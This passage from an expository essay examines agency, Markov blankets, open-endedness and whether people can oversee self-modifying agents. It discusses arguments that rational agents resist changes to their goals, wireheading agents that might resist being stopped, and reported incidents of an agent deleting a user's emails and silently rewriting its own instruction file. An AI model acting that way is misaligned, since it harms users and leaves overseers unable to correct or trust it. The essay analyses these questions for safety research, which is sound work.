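A defender of Rosen can reply that solving the equations is not the same as simulating an organism. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) maintains that closure is all-or-nothing and that adding mechanical parts to a system never produces it, just as a chain of ever shorter straight lines can approximate a curve without becoming one. This analogy weakens the reply, because a close enough approximation is all that most people want from a simulation. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive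 cognitive science*, also objects to the premises of Rosen's argument that an organism's model does not change over time and does not depend on what the organism is made from.

Rosen's claim about computability therefore remains unproven, but his question is useful to ask about software. The coding agent can produce its next program but not the computer that runs it, the electricity or the gate, so it is far from closure.

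### Markov blankets

Another approach ignores how a boundary arises and looks for it in statistics. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as part of his work on networks of variables. A set of variables $B$ separates an inside $I$ from an outside $E$ if, once we know the state of $B$, learning the state of $E$ tells us nothing more about $I$:

$$P(I \mid B, E) = P(I \mid B).$$

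The Markov blanket of $I$ is the smallest set that does this, according to the definition in *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026).

A thermostat has a sensor and a controller. The room is equally likely to be cold or warm. The sensor reads it correctly with probability 0.9, and the controller then follows the sensor with probability 0.9, turning the heating on for "cold" and off for "warm". We ignore the heating's effect on the room for now. If the room is cold, the heating goes on with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and if it is warm, with probability 0.18. The controller and the room are therefore related. But if we know that the sensor reads "cold", the probability that the heating goes on is 0.9 whether the room is cold or warm, so the sensor is a Markov blanket between the controller and the room.

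Now suppose there is a leak: with probability 0.2, the room's temperature directly affects the controller's circuit and makes it respond correctly regardless of the sensor. If the sensor reads "cold" and the room is cold, the heating goes on with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92$. If the sensor reads "cold" but the room is warm, the probability is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

| Sensor | Room | Chance of heating, no leak | Chance of heating, with leak |
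|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Cold | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cold | Warm | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Warm | Cold | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Warm | Warm | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With the leak, the state of the room matters even when we know the sensor's reading, so the sensor is no longer a blanket. But given that reading, the room and the controller share only about 0.02 bits of information, so the leak is small by this measure. An exact definition allows no leak, but a practical one would need a threshold, which the mathematics does not provide.

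The neuroscientist Karl Friston made the Markov blanket part of the free energy principle, a theory of how systems maintain themselves. He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) uses this division to identify the agent within a larger physical system. Friston also claims that the internal states can be interpreted as making approximate Bayesian inferences about the external ones, updating probabilities in light of evidence. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) explains that this interpretation requires both a blanket and a smooth map between the average internal state and the average external state for each state of the blanket.

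Take, for example, the thermostat without the leak. When the sensor reads "cold", the room is cold with probability 0.9 and the heating is on with probability 0.9. When it reads "warm", both probabilities are 0.1. On average, the controller's state matches the probability that the room is cold, so we could say that the controller estimates the temperature. The match is symmetric, so we could equally say that the room estimates the controller's state.

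Critics say that blankets are too easy to find. In a network of variables like Pearl's, every variable has one. In our example, the room's blanket is the sensor, and the sensor's blanket consists of the room and the controller. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* identifies a cup's blanket with its surface, including the handle. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* describes the resulting charge of a "Markov blanket trick". According to this charge, anyone who draws a blanket after the fact can redescribe any process as inference, which makes claims of inference hard to falsify.

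The same paper summarises an objection that Bruineberg and colleagues made in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They argue that the literature confuses Pearl's Markov blanket, a pattern in probabilities, with Friston's, which also restricts how influence flows between the inside and the outside.

All influence between the inside and the outside can pass through a blanket whose present state does not separate them in Pearl's sense. Suppose the blanket's state is a fresh coin flip every second, and the inside and the outside each copy the blanket's state from the second before. The inside and the outside then always match, but the blanket's present state gives no information about their common value. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) finds a similar problem in two standard physical models, in which a lack of direct connections does not guarantee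 a blanket. The problem is relevant to living things because they are never in equilibrium. A blanket can therefore be missing where a physical boundary exists, even though blankets are easy to find when one can choose the variables freely.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues, in reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, that Markov blankets fall on a continuum from modelling tools to real boundaries. This may be true, but determining where a system falls on that continuum still requires evidence beyond the blanket itself.

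Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, show that different papers define a Markov blanket in ways that are not equivalent, and they give counterexamples to the original lemma that connects blankets to inference. They add that these errors don't rule out the general idea. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that of these points "some are correct and none confound" the principle. The two sides are partly discussing different claims, because later versions of the theory differ from the one Biehl and colleagues examined. A proof that relies on a Markov blanket should therefore state which definition it uses.

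*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that having a Markov blanket does not make a system alive, autonomous or an agent. Its theory of agency is based on how a system maintains itself, and it uses Markov blankets only to redescribe systems that meet this standard.

### When a bounded thing is an agent

In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), David Krakauer and colleagues treat an individual as a part of the world that carries information from its past into its future. Let $S_t$ be the state of a system at time $t$ and $E_t$ the state of its environment. Together, they reveal a certain amount about the system's next state, which we can split into two parts:

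$$I(S_t, E_t; S_{t+1}) = I(S_t; S_{t+1}) + I(E_t; S_{t+1} \mid S_t).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, measured in bits. The first term on the right is the information provided by the system's own past, and the second is what the environment adds. Krakauer and colleagues use quantities of this kind to distinguish organismal, colonial and driven forms of individuality, which differ in how much the system inherits from its past and how much it depends on its environment.

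Suppose now that the thermostat is perfectly accurate and its switch copies the state the room was in one step earlier. The room is equally likely to be cold or warm overall, and at each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The thermostat's past then provides 0.53 bits of information about its next state, and the room's present state adds 0.47. All of the 0.53 bits come from the room, which changes slowly. Once we know the room's present state, the thermostat's past adds no information. Counting the information from a system's own past first can therefore make a driven system look as if it has a fair amount of individuality.

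The coding agent scores much better. Most of its program and memory stays the same from one step to the next, so even someone who knew everything about the software it was working on could learn a lot about its future from its past. But the measure captures persistence, which is not enough for agency, since an archived copy of the agent on an unplugged disk would score at least as well even though it does nothing.

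Digital systems also raise the problem of copies. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that no information measure of their contents can distinguish two identical objects. It proposes changing one and checking whether the other changes too. If two identical coding agents run on separate machines, editing a file in one doesn't affect the other, so they are two individuals. If both load the file from a shared folder, the edit changes both, and the case for counting them as two is weaker.

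*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also uses interventions, but to test for agency. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would be different if its actions had different effects, and uses this definition to derive an algorithm for finding agents in data.

We can apply the test to the thermostat by replacing the heater with a cooler. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so it fails the test. An engineer who had known about the cooler would have wired the thermostat the other way round. If we count the engineer as part of the system, the system passes. We have to decide which processes to include before we apply the test, so the test doesn't find the boundary.

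Suppose the command that the coding agent uses to run the tests now deletes them. If the agent notices, it will stop using the command. Its policy in the formal sense has not changed, despite what looks like a clear pass, because the table that maps histories to actions already contained its response to deleted tests.

To make sense of this test, we can either take "policy" to mean the agent's current habits, which do change, or ask whether training would have produced a different table if commands had always had different effects. By the second standard, an agent could pass even if its program never changed after training and it received no feedback. Anyone who claims that a system is an agent in this sense should therefore say at what stage it could have adapted.

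Kenton and colleagues note that people who analyse the safety of machine learning systems often assume a causal model of the agent, and that a wrong model can lead to mistakes. For instance, an engineer might treat the gate as a fixed filter that has no influence on which rewrites the coding agent proposes. The engineer could test this by making the gate reject long rewrites. If the agent then starts to propose shorter ones, its behaviour depends on how the gate works, and the engineer's model is wrong.

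### Agents inside their environment

The tests so far assume an outside observer who can mark a system's boundary and study it, but the agent itself has no such outside view. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the problems that arise when an agent is part of the environment it is reasoning about.

Choosing an action is hard to define when the agent is part of its environment. In the standard model, the environment is like a function, so the agent can feed in each possible action and compare the results. An embedded agent's action is itself a fact about the world. Suppose a program has to choose between $5 and $10, and can prove from its own code that it will take the $5. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So "if I take the $10, I will get nothing" is true, and a program that compared its options this way could take the $5 as a result.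 The program needs a sensible account of what would happen if it did something it will not do, and logic alone does not provide one.

The agent's model of the world must fit inside the world. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes an agent as an automaton whose inputs, outputs and internal state are all part of a larger computational system. It proves that the size of the internal state limits the agent's capacity. For example, an agent with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. A world consisting of those 10 bits and one more has 2,048, so the agent cannot have a separate state for each state of the world.

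Unlimited computing power does not solve the problem. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below. AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that if AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among those it considers. Theorems that assume otherwise no longer apply.

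One possible repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations, instead of treating its actions as free choices. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) focus on a variant of this kind in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they aim to state precisely the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as an embedded agent and prove that they occur. The history this variant predicts includes its own actions, so it must model an uncomputable policy.

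An embedded agent is also made of parts that its environment can change. The glider is made of the same cells as the rest of the grid, and most things it meets destroy it rather than give it an observation. Similarly, if the coding agent's files share a disk with the software it repairs, a delete command with a mistyped path could remove part of its memory or its gate. A single command on that disk can both act on the world and change the agent's next policy, whereas Everitt and colleagues' model treats these as separate parts of an action and assumes that the agent's beliefs about the world do not depend on which policy it chooses.

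## What counts as endless novelty

Weinbaum and Veitas describe open-ended intelligence as continually producing things that did not exist before. If every difference counts as new, even a random number generator meets this standard. Researchers have therefore looked for definitions of open-endedness that include biological evolution but exclude noise and mere counting. The choice of definition matters for safety because a common argument is that nobody can certify an endlessly novel system in advance.

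### Surprising but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start from an observer who watches a system and tries to predict its products. The products could be aircraft designs, academic papers or successive versions of a program. After seeing products 1 to $t$, the observer predicts a later product $T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ is a number that is higher the worse the prediction turns out to be. The system is novel if

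$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

and learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, then for each later product there is an even later one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that a longer history always improves the prediction of a product still to come. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable.

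The loss also determines what counts as interesting. A student who reads a laboratory's papers will probably ignore the font, so papers that changed only in font would offer that student nothing new. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore what the system produces and find novelty in things the observer made up.

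Random noise shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose a system flips the same coin at every step, and the observer doesn't know whether the coin is fair. The observer learns how often it lands heads, so predictions improve. But from any given history, flip 1,000 is no harder to predict than flip 20, so the system is not novel. Now suppose the system flips one fair coin at step 1, two at step 2, and $T$ at step $T$. The loss on product $T$ is always $T$ bits, so later products are harder to predict. But earlier flips don't help the observer predict later ones, so the system is not learnable. Hughes and colleagues make similar points with a television that shows static and one that keeps switching to unrelated random channels.

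A counter that adds one forever is a harder case. An observer who has noticed the rule predicts every number perfectly, so the loss is always zero and the counter is neither novel nor learnable. Another observer might always guess that future numbers will equal the last one seen, and measure the loss by how far off the guess is. This loss is $T-t$, which rises with $T$ and falls with $t$, so the counter meets both conditions and is open-ended for this observer. Hughes and colleagues suggest limiting "reasonable" observers to those who approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that, like AIXI, favours simpler explanations. Such an observer would soon work out the counter's rule. They say it is an open question whether all reasonable observers would agree about less trivial systems.

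The paper's main example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, a program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. It produces a series of policies in training. Experts find these novel because AlphaGo wins with moves that professionals would rarely consider. The policies are also learnable, since people who study AlphaGo's games do better against it. But an oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in them, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them.

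The novelty also does not have to last forever. AdA, an agent trained on up to 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated world, stopped showing much that was new after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of a month. Other researchers have since applied the definition to their own work. For example, *ROTATE* (2025) argues that its method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners meets the definition.

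Biological evolution fits the general idea well. Somebody who knew only single-celled life would struggle to predict a beetle, while somebody who knew other insects would find it easier. But the learnability formula requires every extra product to improve the prediction of every later one, and a long record of successful dinosaurs could easily have made the later spread of mammals harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues offer a weaker version that lets the loss rise with some small probability. Even that version would be difficult to test, because the formulas average over repeated runs of the same system and we have only one biosphere.

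*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) focuses on usefulness rather than surprise. It defines an environment as open-ended if an agent can keep improving its performance only by continuing to acquire information, at a rate that does not shrink to zero. Unlimited rewards are not enough. If a game awards one more point each time the player presses the same button, the score can grow forever without the player learning anything more.

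### Systems that never repeat

Some systems must eventually run out of novelty for any observer. For example, a row of 10 cells, each either 0 or 1, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states. After 1,024 steps, the row has been through 1,025 states, counting the initial one, so at least one state has occurred twice. If each state determines the next, whatever followed that state the first time must follow it again, and the row repeats the same cycle forever. A row that counts up in binary, for instance, returns to 0 after reaching 1,023.

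Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, base their definition of open-ended evolution on this limit, which they call the Poincaré recurrence time. They divide a system into two interacting parts, an "organism" and an environment. Open-ended evolution requires the organism to show both unbounded evolution and innovation. It shows unbounded evolution if its sequence of states, or of rules, runs longer than the recurrence time of an isolated organism of the same size without repeating. It shows innovation if no isolated organism with a fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states.

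Outside influence can easily make the 10 cells exceed the limit. Suppose a switch outside the row makes the counter add 1 and 2 alternately, so it runs through 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on. The sequence takes 2,048 steps to repeat, which makes it unbounded. The counter first goes from 0 to 1, but when it returns to 0 at step 683, it goes to 2. No fixed rule can give the same state two different successors, so the sequence is also innovative.

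The counter with its switch therefore meets both definitions, although its behaviour is easy to predict. The result also depends on what we count as part of the system. If we count the switch as an eleventh cell, the whole has 2,048 states, repeats after exactly 2,048 steps and is not open-ended. *A Matter of Time* uses a stricter test, which requires novelty to keep exceeding what a fixed, finite description can generate. The counter and switch fail this test, as does any other deterministic program running alone.

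Adams and colleagues ran simulations to find out which kinds of rule change produce open-ended evolution most often. Their organisms were rings of three to seven cells, where each cell's next state depended on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both definitions.

| What changes the organism's rule | 3 cells | 5 cells | 7 cells |
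|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own state and rule, with an environment of equal size | 0.02 | 3.41 | 1.06 |
| An eight-cell environment alone | 42.47 | 10.43 | 0.70 |
| Chance | 7.42 | 2.76 | 0.0005 |

With eight cells, they found no cases when the rule changed by chance or in response to the environment alone. When the organism's own state played a part, the percentage declined less, and larger environments increased it. At seven cells it reached 5.34% with the largest environments they tried. They conclude that only this mechanism scales. It also most resembles the coding agent, whose rewrites depend on both its current program and the software it works on.

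The evidence for scaling is weak, however, because the organisms were tiny and the percentages for the favoured mechanism fluctuated, falling to 0.03% at six cells. The design also caused part of the decline for the environment alone, because the recurrence time doubles with each cell added to the organism, while the environment that drives it stayed the same size.

The recurrence test is impractical for much larger systems. A row of 100 cells has about $10^{30}$ states, so at a billion steps a second it could run for 40 trillion years before it had to repeat. Adams and colleagues suggest counting rule changes instead, because in their simulations the number of changes rose almost in proportion to the recurrence time. But a coding agent that kept switching between the same two versions of itself would also score very high on this measure.

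Under their definition, no finite deterministic system can be open-ended by itself. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) takes a similar view of individual intelligences. Every physical system is finite, so either unlimited novelty does not occur in practice or it comes from outside the individual.

### Growing complexity and undecidability

In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil remove the limit on size. They assume a deterministic system that a program can simulate and that has infinitely many possible states. In their basic definition, such a system is open-ended if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one.

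Legg and Hutter measure an environment's complexity by the length of its shortest program. If numbers are measured the same way, even the endless counter is open-ended, because only finitely many numbers have programs below any given length. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore define a strong form of open-endedness, in which complexity must also never fall back by much. The counter fails this requirement because it passes numbers whose 1,000 binary digits look random, each of which takes a program of about 1,000 bits to print, and then reaches $2^{1000}$. A very short program can print that number, since its binary form is a 1 followed by 1,000 zeros.

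Their main theorem uses complexity measures that treat random numbers as simple. One is sophistication, roughly the length of the part of an object's short description that captures its structure, leaving out whatever is random. A system is adapted to its environment at a given time if a program of at most $\epsilon$ bits can compute the environment from the system's state. If the system is adapted infinitely often and its adapted states show the strong form of open-endedness, then no program can compute the times of adaptation, even from a complete description of the system, its starting state and its environment. No program can even list infinitely many of those times.

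The proof is by contradiction. If a program could compute the time of the $i$-th adaptation, it could run the system up to that time and compute the $i$-th adapted state from the number $i$. For infinitely many values of $i$, the digits of $i$ are random and contribute no structure, so all the structure in those states comes from the program, whose length is fixed. The sophistication of those states can grow at most about as fast as $\log\log i$, which is extremely slow. Complexity therefore repeatedly drops, and the strong form fails.

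These assumptions are very hard to satisfy together. If a program can simulate both the system and its environment, another program can try every pairing of a time with a candidate program of up to $\epsilon$ bits, running each for longer and longer, and list the time whenever a candidate succeeds. It would eventually list every adapted time, which is impossible under the theorem. So the complete set of adapted states of such a system cannot show the strong form, although some selection of them might. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example of the strong form, based on Gregory Chaitin's model of digital organisms that evolve to name ever larger numbers. They acknowledge that running it would require solving the halting problem.

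The theorem connects open-endedness with undecidability only in an idealised setting. It does not apply directly to real computers, because they have finitely many states. It also concerns when a system is adapted, not whether a proposed rewrite is an improvement.

All of these definitions leave something for an evaluator to choose, and the choice can change the verdict:

| Definition | What the evaluator chooses | Endless counter | Random noise |
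|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | The observer and the loss | Open-ended only for an observer who misses the rule | Not open-ended |
| Adams and colleagues | The organism's boundary and the isolated systems to compare it with | Not open-ended, because its rule never changes | Random rule changes sometimes pass in small systems |
| Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (strong form) | The complexity measure, the environment and $\epsilon$ | Not open-ended | Outside the definition, which covers deterministic systems |

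Only Hughes and colleagues make the definition depend on what an observer knows, so their definition is the natural one to use when asking whether people can supervise an open-ended system.

### From unpredictable to unsafe

Suppose engineers write the coding agent's gate after studying its first 10 versions, and then leave the gate alone. The argument that this is unsafe goes as follows:

1. If the agent is open-ended, some later versions will always be harder to predict from what the engineers knew at version 10.
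2. The gate depends on what the engineers knew at version 10.
3. A gate is unreliable for versions that its designers could not predict.
4. Therefore the gate will eventually become unreliable.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. They conclude that open-ended AI is intrinsically unpredictable, which limits anyone's ability to foresee harm.

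The premise about prediction is true by definition, but it is weaker than it sounds because "harder to predict" could mean harder by a tiny amount. Each of the three loss formulas below satisfies both novelty and learnability. The table compares an observer who stopped learning at step 10 with one who has seen every product before the one being predicted.

| Loss $\ell(t,T)$ | Stopped at 10, product 100 | Stopped at 10, product 1,000 | Up to date, product 100 | Up to date, product 1,000 |
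|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t - 1/T$ | 0.09 | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| $T - t$ | 90 | 990 | 1 | 1 |
| $T^2 - t^2$ | 9,900 | 999,900 | 199 | 1,999 |

With the formula $1/t - 1/T$, the loss of the observer who stopped at step 10 never reaches 0.1, so a gate from that time might work forever. With the other two formulas, the loss grows without limit. We cannot tell from the definition alone which kind of system we have.

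The argument's weakest premise is that a gate is unreliable for unpredictable versions. A program that checks whether a list is in alphabetical order works on every list, however surprising. Similarly, provided the isolation holds, a gate that runs each version of the coding agent without a network connection can prevent it from contacting other machines, even if its code is unpredictable. The argument is much stronger against checks that rely on resemblance to past cases, such as a reward model trained on earlier versions or a test suite written for familiar bugs.

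Unpredictability also does not imply harm. A system could invent ever stranger chess puzzles without endangering anyone. Sheth and colleagues therefore add a measure of harm, $h$. At time $t$, the estimated risk of a later product $A_{t'}$ is

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t],$$

where $M_t$ stands for what the observer has learned so far. A product is acceptably safe if this risk is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails, on their definition, if one later product is below the threshold and an even later one is above it.

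This formula does not cover the most worrying case, in which both risk estimates are low but the later product turns out to be harmful anyway. In the formula, both risks are estimated from what the observer knows at time $t$, so an observer who did the calculation would already see the danger and could refuse to certify the later product. Novelty also does not imply that either failure will happen. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel formula about alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

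They also cite incidents with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on its user's behalf. In one, the agent deleted emails from a user's inbox after losing an instruction to ask first. This shows that an agent can lose a safeguard during a long task, but deleting emails is not a novel behaviour. In another report, which is more relevant to self-modification, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file guiding its behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks.

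### Whether people can keep up

A natural reply to the argument is that engineers can keep learning after version 10. An open-ended system is learnable by definition, so engineers who study each new version will predict later ones better and can update the gate as they go.

Learnability is too weak to support this reply. It requires only that an observer predict a given product better from a longer history than from a shorter one. An observer who has seen every earlier product need not predict product 1,000 as well as product 100. If the loss is $T-t$, this observer's loss on the next product is always 1. If the loss is $T^2-t^2$, each new product the observer sees improves its predictions of later ones, but its loss on the next product keeps growing.

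Human memory sets another limit. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles. Eventually the reader starts to forget earlier ones, which makes later ones harder to follow. Forgetting what a derivative is, for example, makes the chain rule harder to understand. At that point a longer history no longer helps, and the system stops being learnable for that person. A society can go further than an individual by compressing its knowledge into a form its collective memory can hold, but this takes time.

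Speed may be the tightest constraint. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch, a system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. A person who spent one minute on each iteration and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to review them all. Reviewers can look at a small selection instead, but then they depend on whatever makes the selection.

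Sheth and colleagues suggest using monitors that need little compute to screen every product and pass doubtful ones to more capable reviewers. They also suggest limiting how much each product may differ from the last, which could keep changes small enough to understand. For the coding agent, such a limit could keep each review manageable, but the engineers would still have to compare the current version with the original to catch gradual drift. A third proposal is overseers that evolve along with the system. These might keep pace where people cannot, but if they are open-ended too, people face the same problem in supervising them.

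A human observer can probably keep up with a system that is slow or works in a narrow field, as expert players did with AlphaGo. The definition of open-endedness doesn't guarantee that people can keep up with a fast, general system. Hughes and colleagues correctly observe that a system people can no longer understand is no longer open-ended for them, but it can keep running.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They argue that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together, because safety solutions may depend on a system's design. In their view, a system is worth building only if people can understand and direct it. Since some failures may be impossible to foresee, they also want safety measures that adapt and grow stronger as problems appear.

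Sheth and colleagues put more weight on acting early. They call for continuous evaluation instead of one-time tests, and for mandatory audits of sufficiently capable systems. They claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They support this with examples but do not prove it, and a faster and more accurate gate could presumably improve safety without reducing speed or novelty. In their introduction, they ask for the risks to be addressed "before further development", but in replying to critics they deny that they want to constrain development broadly.

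The demand in their title concerns deployment and is easier to defend. Even an observer who keeps learning can learn from a harmful product only after it appears. Engineers can undo the damage and correct the gate in an isolated test environment, but they may not be able to outside one.

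## When a rational agent keeps its goals

An open-ended system may develop goals that nobody foresaw. The goals of an agent that chooses its actions by a utility function should be more predictable, because the agent has a reason to keep the goal it has. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted.

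The argument goes as follows:

1. An agent takes the available action with the highest expected utility, according to its present utility function.
2. Changing that function, or letting someone else change it, is one of the available actions.
3. After a change, the agent will pursue the new goal instead of the old one.
4. An agent that pursues a different goal usually achieves less of the old one.
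5. Therefore the agent will usually reject the change, and will try to stop others from making it.

Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. If someone tried to make the robot value checkers too, it would resist, because the change would lead it to play less chess.

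The premise that agents maximise expected utility needs support, since many programs have no explicit utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive between them forever and end up no better off. He expects a self-improving system to find and remove such flaws until it behaves like a maximiser of expected utility. Even if he is right, a system could damage its goals before it reaches that point.

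Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent is already a maximiser and examine the rest of the argument. They find that the argument holds only if the agent values the future in a particular way.

### Three ways to value a change

In the policy-modification model, each action also specifies the agent's next policy. In the utility-modification model, each action instead specifies the next utility function, so $a_t = (\check{a}_t, u_{t+1})$, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. The agent can make any change at any step. Two design choices determine which changes it prefers: whether it scores the future with its present utility function or the new one, and whether it predicts its future actions from its present policy or the new one.

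Let $h$ be the history, $u$ the present utility function and $\pi$ the policy under evaluation. The action $a$ combines an ordinary action with a new utility function $u'$, for which $\pi'$ is an optimal policy. The history after the next observation is $h'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible observations. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions, simplified here:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u'(h') + \gamma V_{\pi}(h')\right]$$

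$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(h') + \gamma V_{\pi}(h')\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(h') + \gamma V_{\pi'}(h')\right]$$

In each line, $V$ is the value of continuing with the policy in its subscript, calculated in the same way. A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function for every step but overlooks how self-modification will affect its behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present function, and correctly predicts that it will behave differently after the modification.

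Everitt and colleagues' main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and its utility is the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1, which gives every possible history the maximum score.

Suppose good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, arbitrary moves earn 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent with the constant utility function has no reason to prefer one move to another, so we assume it moves arbitrarily. In the formal model, the agent can make a chess move and change its utility function in the same step.

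| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of switching to the constant 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its function |

All three agents value keeping the function at $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step after switching, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent thinks it will go on playing well after switching, so it is indifferent between keeping the function and switching. The realistic agent expects one good move followed by arbitrary ones, for a total of $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1.5$.

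If the ignorant agent happens to switch, it gets 1.5 by its original standard instead of the 6 it expected. The hedonistic agent may do even worse, because it has no reason to care about its move in the current step either.

### Why the realistic agent is safe

Everitt and colleagues prove that these outcomes extend well beyond chess. For a hedonistic agent, a policy that selects the constant 1 at every step has the value $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest any future can have, so no other policy beats it. The same holds if the agent correctly predicts its later behaviour, so better predictions would not fix the problem, which comes from scoring the future with the new utility function. Everitt and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to go on enjoying its scores, and might be hard for people to stop.

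An ignorant agent predicts all its later actions from its old policy, so changing which policy it adopts next makes no difference to the value it calculates. It could therefore install a disastrous policy by accident.

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function. Every policy the agent later adopts then also chooses optimal actions by the original utility function, in every history that actually occurs.

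The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent's policy is optimal at some step, but the agent then hands over to a policy that would choose suboptimally after some observation $e$. The agent could have taken the same action in the world and handed over to its initial policy instead. The initial policy would do at least as well after every observation, and strictly better after $e$. In this model the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so handing over to the initial policy has strictly higher expected utility. The agent's choice was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

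For example, if $e$ has a probability of 0.01 and the worse policy would lose 2 units of utility after it, handing over to that policy lowers expected utility by $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 2 = 0.018$. A perfect optimiser would reject the change because of this tiny loss, but an agent that tolerates small errors might accept it.

The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. A new policy might respond terribly in situations that follow an action the agent never took. This never matters in the model, but it could matter in practice if a fault or an engineer put the agent in such a situation.

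Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar result. His agent also chooses its next policy along with each action, and values the choice in the realistic way. Hibbard shows that the agent always keeps its present policy, assuming it changes only when another policy is strictly better.

Because of this assumption about ties, Hibbard shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. An ignorant agent also has such a policy. In the chess example, that policy keeps the utility function when both options seem to be worth 6. Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption and show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in the sense of their theorem. The agent may still rewrite itself, but only in ways that leave its actual choices optimal.

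Both results also require a constant discount factor. Suppose instead that an agent always weights the current step and the next one equally and ignores later steps. It can collect 1 point at step 2, or wait and collect 3 at step 3. At step 1, it counts only steps 1 and 2, so it wants to collect the 1 point. At step 2, it counts steps 2 and 3, so it will want to wait. The agent at step 1 therefore has a reason to rewrite its later self, even though both selves value points in the same way.

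### Agents whose programs can be destroyed

Everitt and colleagues let only the agent change itself. Ring and Orseau had gone further in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. This makes the agent mortal, meaning that its program could turn into one that no longer optimises its utility function. In their companion paper for the same conference, the environment can only read the program.

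Their agents also have a delusion box, which is a program the agent can write to alter its observations before they arrive. Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent:

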